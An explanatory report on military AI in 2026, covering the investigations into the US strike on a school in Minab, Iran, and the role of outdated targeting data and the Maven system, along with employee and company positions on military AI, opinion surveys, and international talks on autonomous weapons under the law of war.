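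Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. The highest comes from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults. US senators put the toll at 175 or more, including about 120 children, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). In March the head of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said more than 168 people had died, according to UN News, but the mission later counted 157, including 123 children. The later UN figure is probably the best, since the mission had more time to check it. The senators' estimate for children is close to the mission's, and the two differ mainly on how many adults died.

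#### What the inquiries have established

Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that within a week, US military analysts had finished the first two stages of a routine damage assessment, which indicated that an American strike had hit the school. In March, two officials told reporters that a military investigation had reached the same conclusion in its preliminary findings, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

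The public still had no official account months later. A general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly submitted a first version of the investigation's report in April, and Central Command held on to it. As of early July, nobody had ordered the last stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the general's inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years.

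President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." By 23 October the Pentagon had not published its findings, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg had reported a week earlier that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

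The UN mission did publish its findings. It concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to Moffett, this was because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The mission could not question the American officers who approved it, so what is known about their decisions comes from anonymous sources. Their accounts, given to several news organisations, fit together fairly well:

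1. The school had once been part of the neighbouring military compound but had been separate for years. US military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Central Command set the coordinates for the strike with outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.
2. Years before the war, an analyst had noticed changes at the site. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's computer systems did not share information properly, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times.
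3. The platform used to develop targets contained alerts that the intelligence was out of date and needed checking again. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Cohen both report.
4. The Maven Smart System included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, Bloomberg's sources said.
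5. The military's specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions that had reduced the team's role.

#### AI, old data or human error?

Old data is the best-supported cause and appears in every detailed account. Humans decided to ignore the alerts, but the role AI played is still unresolved.

Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people alone. They say the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance from satellite images and other intelligence. It was probably on a list that the United States had built over decades, and people would have reviewed the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The sources say AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets.

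Bloomberg's sources give Maven a larger role, but the two accounts are compatible. Maven seems to have taken a wrong entry from an old database and passed it on to the target list for the first day, where some staff gave it more weight because it came from Maven. It probably didn't discover the school or misread a picture of it. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a model such as Claude had apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target, although early reports had blamed a chatbot.

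David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is very likely true, but it doesn't rule out that the person approved a wrong recommendation without checking it. In the experiments on automation bias, people made every final choice, and many still followed bad advice.

The United States has made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, its forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. According to TRT World, flawed intelligence was to blame, and the CIA's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

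Maven may still have made such mistakes more likely by speeding up targeting, since an army that strikes more targets from the same faulty database will hit more civilian buildings. But Minab is a poor example, because the school was next to a naval base that the United States would probably have attacked early in any war with Iran, and a slower campaign might have hit it too.

It is also possible that more AI would have saved the children. Lewis and Ilachinski had proposed software that compares old images of a target with new ones, which might well have revealed a school. After the strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian.

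These changes address the right problem, but they may not have been enough. Maven still can't correct the master database that the wrong entry came from. Its image recognition may also be unreliable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. The current version may be much better. More seriously, the targeting platform already warned that the intelligence was old, and commanders in a hurry went ahead anyway, so they could have ignored better warnings too.

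### The strikes nobody hears about

A thorough investigation of a single strike can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. The Minab case also shows that any one of three safeguards might have prevented the strike: a correct database entry, a second look at the alerts, or a review of the file by the civilian-harm team.

An investigation of a single strike can't show how often such failures happen. One school isn't enough to calculate the error rate across the 13,000 or so American targets in Iran. Minab drew attention because so many children died in one place. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how its researchers spent months recording the victims' names and ages. Few people would do that much work on a strike that killed one person.

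Autonomous drones are even harder to count. The Bakhmut test stayed out of the news for about two years. Ukraine is also testing drones that choose their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, and Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks. That could mean that nobody has died, or that nobody who examined a body or a wreck there has told a journalist.

Successes leave even less evidence. According to the experts Semafor consulted, the school would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. There would then have been no crater, list of victims or UN report, and perhaps only a deleted line in a classified database. The public has no way of knowing whether Maven has ever helped an analyst remove a clinic or a school from a list. A collection of investigated strikes will therefore make any targeting system look worse than it is, whether or not it uses AI.

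Armies could fill part of this gap. Central Command could count how often Maven's new checks lead somebody to take a target off the list. Analysts would then need to confirm that each building was civilian and that people were in it, because otherwise the count would include false alarms and empty houses. Central Command would also need to compare the count with the number of civilian buildings Maven puts on the list. If Maven recommended ten schools and its checks caught nine, those nine should not count as schools saved, because Maven itself had recommended them as targets.

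## What AI researchers, soldiers and the public say

Armies don't publish such counts, so outsiders have to judge the software partly by expert opinion. *Nature*'s editorial said that many AI researchers think frontier models can't perform reliably or within the laws of war. Hundreds of people at AI companies signed letters about military AI in early 2026, but their main demands were about which uses to forbid, not how well the models work.

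### What employees signed

In late February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the number soon passed 450, with almost 400 from Google, and that about half gave their names. By 10 March it was nearly 900, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist,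 Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits on its Gemini models.

The open letter's demand does not mention reliability or the law of war. Someone could sign it because models make mistakes, because they believe machines should never decide to kill, or because the Pentagon was threatening a rival company. The demand also does not cover most decision support, since an officer who approves a target suggested by software provides at least nominal human oversight.

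More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Dean, backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. The passage Nolan quotes from their brief is about damage to American competitiveness, not about how models perform in war. But Irpan (2026), in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, gives reliability as a reason for signing. Irpan would prefer that fully autonomous weapons not exist at all, and thinks AI isn't reliable enough for them in any case. Irpan makes one exception, for shooting down a missile already in the air when people would be too slow to do it. In June, employees of both companies told the court in California that lethal autonomous weapons pose several risks when nobody oversees them, according to Briseño's *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (2026).

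The month after the editorial, on 27 April, Google employees sent a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported more than 560 signatories, while AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Most signatories worked with Google's AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026).

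This letter comes closer to *Nature*'s position because it covers decision support as well as weapons. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the signatories as writing that AI systems "do make mistakes". Every AI system and every analyst makes mistakes, so it matters how often they do and how serious the mistakes are. The signatories also argued that Google's models could be used in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without their knowledge. Secrecy would also keep them from learning how well the models perform in classified operations.

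The signatories are self-selected, and colleagues who disagree usually have no opposing letter to sign. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so the April signatories made up less than 1% of its staff, though probably a larger share of those who work on AI. The letters support the word "many", but they don't show whether most AI researchers agree.

Google signed a Pentagon contract anyway, as Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reports. Employees had more success in 2018, when their protests helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. Amazon and Microsoft then took over that work.

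### What the developers say about their own models

Amodei has given the clearest verdict of any head of a frontier AI company, saying that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He added that without proper oversight such weapons can't be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He did not mention the law of war, and he supported the military's existing uses of Claude.

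Campaigners have used Amodei's words to support a broader claim. Amnesty International USA quotes him in a statement that says the speed and scale of military AI, together with its poor data, make it arguably impossible to respect distinction, proportionality and precaution sufficiently. Amodei did not make that claim himself, though it may be right. Other rights groups criticised Anthropic's restrictions as too narrow. In a court brief supporting neither side, they argued that the company had overlooked the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI, according to Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026).

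Amodei's objection also depends on the current state of the technology. Shoker points out in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that Anthropic might accept fully autonomous weapons once its models improve, and that nobody outside the company knows what standard the models would have to meet. Models have improved since February, but a better score on a general benchmark wouldn't show whether a model can recognise a soldier who is surrendering.

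Anthropic risked its Pentagon contract by refusing the department's terms, which makes its doubts about autonomous weapons more credible. But it had a commercial reason not to question the analysis and planning tools it was still selling, so its silence about their mistakes is weak evidence that they are reliable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published no error rates from military use.

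OpenAI is more optimistic about its own limits. It says its technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It had avoided classified work because it thought its safeguards and systems weren't ready. By the end of February it was satisfied that they were, and argued that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adopting AI too.

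The contract is less strict than the company's summary. It forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently only in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says it compensates for this by running the models only in the cloud and involving its own engineers and safety researchers. That would keep the models out of a drone that has lost its connection, but they could still give an officer at headquarters a bad suggestion.

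Shoker expects OpenAI to allow its models to work as parts of autonomous weapon systems, however "direct" is defined. Bloomberg reported in February that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's open models. The disputed component was a tool that turns speech into digital commands. OpenAI banned all military use of its models when Shoker joined in 2021 but dropped the ban in 2024. Demand for models that work without the cloud is likely to grow. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations.

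### Researchers who favour military work

Many AI researchers work on military technology. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) urges fellow researchers to refuse such work and documents how common it has become. The chief scientist of Helsing, a German maker of AI-guided drones, used to help run Facebook's AI research laboratory, and the company's researchers publish at major AI conferences. Google has announced a collaboration on generative AI with the arms maker Lockheed Martin, and Microsoft and Meta have agreements with defence companies.

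Money may influence these researchers, just as it may influence the companies. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite figures showing that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related contracts rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, about 95% of all such federal spending. They would oppose even a model that never made a mistake, because they believe that killing a person is an irreparable harm.

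People can favour military AI and still doubt that it is reliable. *Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025) argues that the Pentagon needs AI to deter enemies and fight wars, but lacks the tools to predict how accurate its algorithms will be. Kuntz considers this a risk to both military effectiveness and compliance with the law of war. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sees "a serious case" for autonomy in military systems but warns that trained models can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Investigators could trace the failures of older automated air defences to rules that engineers had written, but tracing the failures of a trained model is much harder.

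Even some people who reject *Nature*'s conclusion agree with its claim about reliability. The claim that models can't operate within the law of war has less support in these letters and statements, which are mostly about autonomous weapons or mistakes in general.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers whether they hold either view. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, asked separately about work on lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance and military logistics, a distinction that would be useful in a new survey. But it asked whether researchers supported such work, not whether the systems could do the job lawfully, and it predates today's frontier models.

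### What officers think

Officers know the military setting better than most developers do, but few researchers have surveyed them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw future generals and admirals. The study dealt with AI for strategic decisions rather than individual targets. It was a conjoint survey, in which researchers vary the features of imaginary systems to find out which features change people's answers.

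Lushenko's research, described in Brookings' *Trust but verify*, suggests that officers don't automatically trust AI. Their trust depended on the level of command at which the military would use the system and on how people would oversee it. Some officers were also willing to support a technology they didn't trust, so an army's decision to buy AI is poor evidence that its officers think it works well.

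The strategic study was published in January 2026, but the officers answered its questions in October 2023, before the US military reportedly used frontier models in the war with Iran. The sample was also American and highly selected. Opinions may not predict behaviour, since an officer who tells a researcher that AI needs close supervision may still accept its suggestion with only 20 seconds to decide. The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues is more useful for predicting behaviour because it recorded what cadets did with advice.

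### What the public thinks

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, provide the best comparison of opinion on decision support and autonomous weapons. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adult internet users for them, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The average ratings in three of the countries were:

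| Use of AI | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.50 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.47 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.52 |
| Identify potential targets for air strikes | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.41 |
| Suggest ways to attack during combat | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 4.15 | 4.98 |

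People in every country surveyed liked the autonomous weapon least, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The most controversial forms of decision support got clearly positive ratings. These averages exclude people who felt unable to judge, about a fifth of the Americans on each question. The survey didn't cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

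The same Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Yet they gave a slightly positive rating to a weapon that makes such decisions on its own. The question called the weapon a "defense system", and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met more opposition. People who thought AI would benefit society were much more likely to support its military use. Moral opposition to autonomous killing mattered less, and made a clear difference mainly for the autonomous weapon.

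Quinnipiac University found much less support for using AI to choose targets. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it telephoned a random sample of 1,397 American adults from 19 to 23 March and asked, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" Overall, 51% were opposed and 36% in favour, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. Americans were almost evenly split on using AI for military surveillance, with 45% in favour and 44% opposed.

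The wording probably explains part of the gap between the two surveys. Software that identifies "potential targets" leaves the choice to a person, while software that "selects" them may seem to make the choice itself. Events may explain some of the rest, since the Ipsos survey ended two days after the war with Iran began and Quinnipiac called people three weeks after the strike on the school in Minab.

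Opposition is stronger in polls about autonomous weapons. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults online on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank (*Flash Survey*, 2026). Of these, 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% favoured research without deployment, and 13% opposed even research. In a separate question, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

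In the same poll, 75% said AI wasn't yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. *Nature* makes a similar claim, but the poll is evidence of public mistrust, not of how the models perform. More than half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute.

Morning Consult (2026) also asked 2,200 American adults whether the military should have safeguards to stop AI from being used to spy on the public at home or to run weapons that nobody supervises. Of those asked, 43% said it definitely should and 23% said it probably should. The interviews took place on 6–8 March (ARI, *New Poll*, 2026). The question combined two uses, so the answers don't show how many people cared about the weapons rather than the surveillance. Americans were more divided when the polling company Gallup asked in 2025 about developing autonomous weapons for conflicts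 with other countries, with 48% opposed.

Opposition is stronger in some places than others. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a 2015 survey in which 71% of respondents preferred their country to use remotely operated weapons rather than lethal autonomous ones. Respondents to a 2024 survey in Japan showed no significant preference between the two.

None of these questions was about whether armies should stop using AI until states agree on rules. People who want a human to approve every strike may be happy for software to suggest the target, so their answers can't be counted as support for the halt that *Nature* proposed.

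## What the law requires and how far new rules have got

*Nature* wanted the halt to last only until states agree on laws, so its case depends partly on gaps in existing law. The law of war already applies to attacks suggested by software, but it is strict in some respects and vague in others.

### One strike under existing law

This strike is invented, but it resembles what Israeli officers have said about Lavender, in an account the IDF rejects. A program rates a man as likely to belong to an armed group. One evening his phone is carried into an apartment where five of his relatives live. An officer looks at the file for 20 seconds, confirms that the target is male and authorises a bomb. The suspect had given the phone to his brother, who has no links to any armed group, and the bomb kills the brother and the five relatives.

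The baker was a civilian, so the principle of distinction protected him. The officer may still not have broken the law, because an honest and reasonable mistake about a target isn't in itself a violation. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on how armies may attack, requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. A program that is right nine times out of ten leaves considerable doubt, but no treaty sets out whether 90% accuracy is too low or 99% is high enough.

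Human Rights Watch argues that officers who can't see how unreliable a program's inferences are cannot comply with the rules of distinction or proportionality, because they have no way to test the information they are judging. This may be too strict, since officers have always acted on reports from informants they never met. But they could at least ask how the informant knew, while a program may give a score without any reasons.

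The officer's legal position is weakest on precautions. The protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. A separate treaty on landmines defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible given the humanitarian and military circumstances. Nobody in the apartment was shooting, so there was time for an analyst to check whether the phone had changed hands or to listen to a call. The army could also have used a smaller bomb or waited until the man left the building. A 20-second check would therefore probably violate the duty, even if the program had been right about the man.

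Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected at the time. The officer expected to kill one junior fighter and five civilians, and the law sets no acceptable ratio of civilian deaths to fighters killed. Many lawyers would call five civilian deaths excessive for one junior fighter, while the Israeli army reportedly allowed up to 20. The program's error rate would hardly affect this judgment, but a false report that the apartment was empty would change it.

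States that have joined the protocol must also review any new weapon, means or method of warfare before they use it, to check whether it would break the law in some or all circumstances. This duty comes from Article 36, which the campaign group is named after. The bomb would pass easily, but a program that ranks suspects may not count as a means or method of warfare, because it doesn't fire anything. Human Rights Watch thinks armies need to review AI in this way, but that reviewers often lack the information to do it properly. Engineers can't easily prove how a probabilistic program will behave, so they rely on simulations and field trials, which reveal only some of its failures.

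Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified Additional Protocol I, but its central rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind them as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. It is less settled whether the duty to review weapons is customary, although the United States conducts such reviews under its own policy.

So existing law probably prohibits the hypothetical strike, without needing to mention AI. The UN mission's finding on the Minab school rested on the same duty to verify targets. But the law lacks detail. For instance, no treaty requires an army to record what the program showed the officer, and without that record an investigator might never learn that the check took 20 seconds.

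### Whether AI needs laws of its own

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules on autonomous weapons and say existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026). In the same report, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks in Geneva, said those who disagree see a gap in accountability, because the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

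The American and Russian position has some merit. General rules don't go out of date when the technology changes, and a precise rule can easily be wrong. For example, a minimum of ten minutes to review each target would be far too long for a missile about to hit a ship, and might still be too short for a family home. New rules also wouldn't restrain an army that ignores the existing ones.

States have often decided that general rules were not enough. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has five protocols, which are separate treaties attached to the main one, each with rules for a particular kind of weapon. One bans blinding lasers, and both the United States and Russia have joined it. The general law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but a specific ban avoids an argument about each case.

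Autonomous weapons also make it harder to apply the general rules. In the invented strike, an officer decided to bomb a particular apartment, so a court would know whose decision to examine. When a drone selects its own target, the last human decision may have been made an hour earlier, when someone launched it towards an area. That person remains responsible for the launch, but may not have been able to foresee whom the drone would kill. One side concludes that nobody may lawfully launch a weapon whose effects they can't foresee, and that the law therefore already covers the problem. The other side wants states to write that conclusion down, because armies will otherwise decide for themselves how much they need to foresee.

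The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promotes the law of war, have called for a treaty to ban two types of autonomous weapon, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ban would cover weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and weapons that deliberately target people. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". He and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, first appealed for a treaty in 2023 and repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that "the risks have intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

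The two bans rest on different arguments. The ban on unpredictable weapons follows almost directly from existing law, since an army can't limit effects it can't foresee. The ban on weapons that target people would apply even to a machine that identified soldiers perfectly, because it depends on the moral claim that a program should not reduce a human life to sensor data. An army could accept the first ban and still reject that claim.

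At a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations put human control first and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Hiebert (2026) quotes the remark in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* and describes China's position as deliberately ambiguous. China has at times said it supports some sort of ban, while its armed forces have been ordering prototypes that can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

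### What American policy adds

If general law is enough, the details have to come from each army's own rules. The United States has more of these than most countries. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, and in 2023 the State Department published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI for other states to endorse. Human Rights Watch objects that such declarations rely on the vague language of "responsibility" and may obscure states' existing obligations.

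The directive covers weapon systems, so it does little to regulate a separate program that ranks targets for an officer. It wouldn't specify how long the officer in the invented strike must look at the file. The law of war would still apply, as would any targeting rules the commander had issued for that campaign.

The Pentagon's AI memorandum of 9 January 2026 pushes in the opposite direction. It includes the demand for "any lawful use" that led to the dispute with Anthropic. It also tells officials to be "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI, as Hiebert quotes it. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, are to help with everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the military's term for carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it.

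None of this repeals the law of war, and some bureaucratic barriers, such as slow procurement forms, protect no one and should go. But a commander in a hurry may also see a second check on old intelligence as a bureaucratic barrier, and in the case of Minab senior commanders reportedly bypassed such a check. A defence secretary can rewrite the department's policy, but a treaty would still bind the next secretary, which is a practical reason to want a treaty even if its rules only repeated what careful armies already do.

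### A summit and an exchange of views

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held since 2023, have had the widest scope of any of the talks but the least legal force. They have covered military AI in general, including decision support. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, three weeks before the US government cut off Anthropic.

Only 35 of the 85 countries that took part in the summit signed its closing document, *Pathways to Action*, Hiebert reports. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, and China had endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in The Hague. The new document was meant to put the general principles of those two meetings into practice. It drew on a report by an international commission of experts,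 who recommended that people remain responsible for a military AI system from design to use, and that no AI ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike.

These countries would have given up little by signing, because the document wasn't binding. Their refusal suggests that they would also resist a treaty. At least three of the four have reportedly used AI to choose or attack targets in recent wars, so the countries with the most relevant experience stayed out. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiment, warned afterwards that talks about military AI could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

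During the summit, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, predicted that the meeting would produce "unenforceable guidelines" and called for laws instead. The coalition wanted the other military AI discussed there to face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons.

In June the UN held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, which the General Assembly had requested in a resolution of 1 December 2025. They were open to governments and outside groups. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, prepared a briefing for the meeting solely about decision support. The group urged states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they had adopted safeguards, and to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force. It also asked them to develop common practices for testing, legal reviews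 and strike investigations.

These requests match *Nature*'s concerns more closely than anything on the CCW's agenda. But the June meeting was an exchange of views, not a negotiation, and could not impose any of the requests.

### The expert group's September report

The CCW is further along on autonomous weapons, after more than a decade of talks. In 2023 its member states told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to CCW (2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so the experts could work on the content without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

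In den Bosch drafted what is known as the rolling text and revised it after each round of talks. The text proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons, ThePrint reports. The phrase combines the American term "judgment" with "control", the term the ICRC prefers. The ICRC and many campaigners ask for meaningful human control, which means that people must understand a use of force, supervise it and be able to stop it. States can agree on the compromise wording more easily because they can interpret it differently, but this also makes it harder to enforce.

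Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but in den Bosch said in March that this deadline would realistically be missed and that it was hard to reach consensus even on non-binding elements. Several European countries had meanwhile left the treaty banning landmines because they felt threatened by Russia, so the politics of arms control were moving away from restrictions.

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons. In den Bosch later told diplomats that the group had adopted its report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Under the consensus rule, any single state could have prevented the adoption.

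Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report of the talks "significantly watered down", though it welcomed the record number of states that now supported negotiations on binding rules. The ICRC (2026) had been fairly satisfied with an August draft, which it thought captured much of what states agreed on and fulfilled the group's task. But it added that a binding treaty would need several more elements to deal with the main problems.

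### How many states want a treaty

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the year before the Review Conference, the meeting in November at which CCW members would decide what to do next. The published counts measure different things, however:

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations within the CCW on the basis of the rolling text |
| September 2026 | More than 70 | The same |
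| 29 October 2026 | 163 | A UN resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |
| November 2026 | 98 | Negotiating a legally binding instrument, or being open to it |

The first two figures come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last is from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count made halfway through the conference. A campaign has an interest in reporting a high number, and "open to" is a broad category. But *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) includes an extract from the Swiss broadcaster swissinfo, which also reported that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban.

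The October vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. Five countries voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Nine abstained. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reasonably presents the result as evidence of broad support for international controls. But the resolution left open whether the instrument would be binding, which probably explains why 65 more states voted for it than the campaign counts as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one.

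The full General Assembly usually votes on the committee's resolutions in December. No vote appears to have taken place by the beginning of that month. A vote could confirm how isolated the opponents are, but it couldn't oblige the CCW to act.

Two plans for negotiations were ready before the conference began. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to lead the conference's work on the subject, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Neither plan specified what the protocol would prohibit. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline and said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless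 waste of resources that states should reject".

### The Review Conference in November

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. On Tuesday Pakistan told the other delegations that the convention's credibility depended on the decision they faced. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within one year.

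The CCW decides by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto. The supporters therefore had to find wording that Russia and the United States would accept. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of how the wording changed:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
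| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, later replaced by an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
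| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Each change removed wording that would have committed states to an outcome. A protocol is a treaty, while an instrument may be a list of recommendations. By Thursday the draft also stated that the new text would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", which reflected the American and Russian view that existing law has no large gap. On Friday few delegates seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols.

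By 2 a.m. on Saturday the supporters had given up the promise of a treaty. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and reportedly also to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m. the text no longer contained either expression.

How much the United States contributed to the result is less clear. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an AP report carried by Arab News, attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. CNA's 2026 article of the same title attributes it to big arms producers, including Russia and the United States. Løvold likewise describes the two countries weakening the text together, with only Russia still opposing the last few words. The decisive meetings were private, so outsiders can't tell whether the United States would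 have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had given way.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. It will also recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding text, according to Jurist. That choice will again require consensus.

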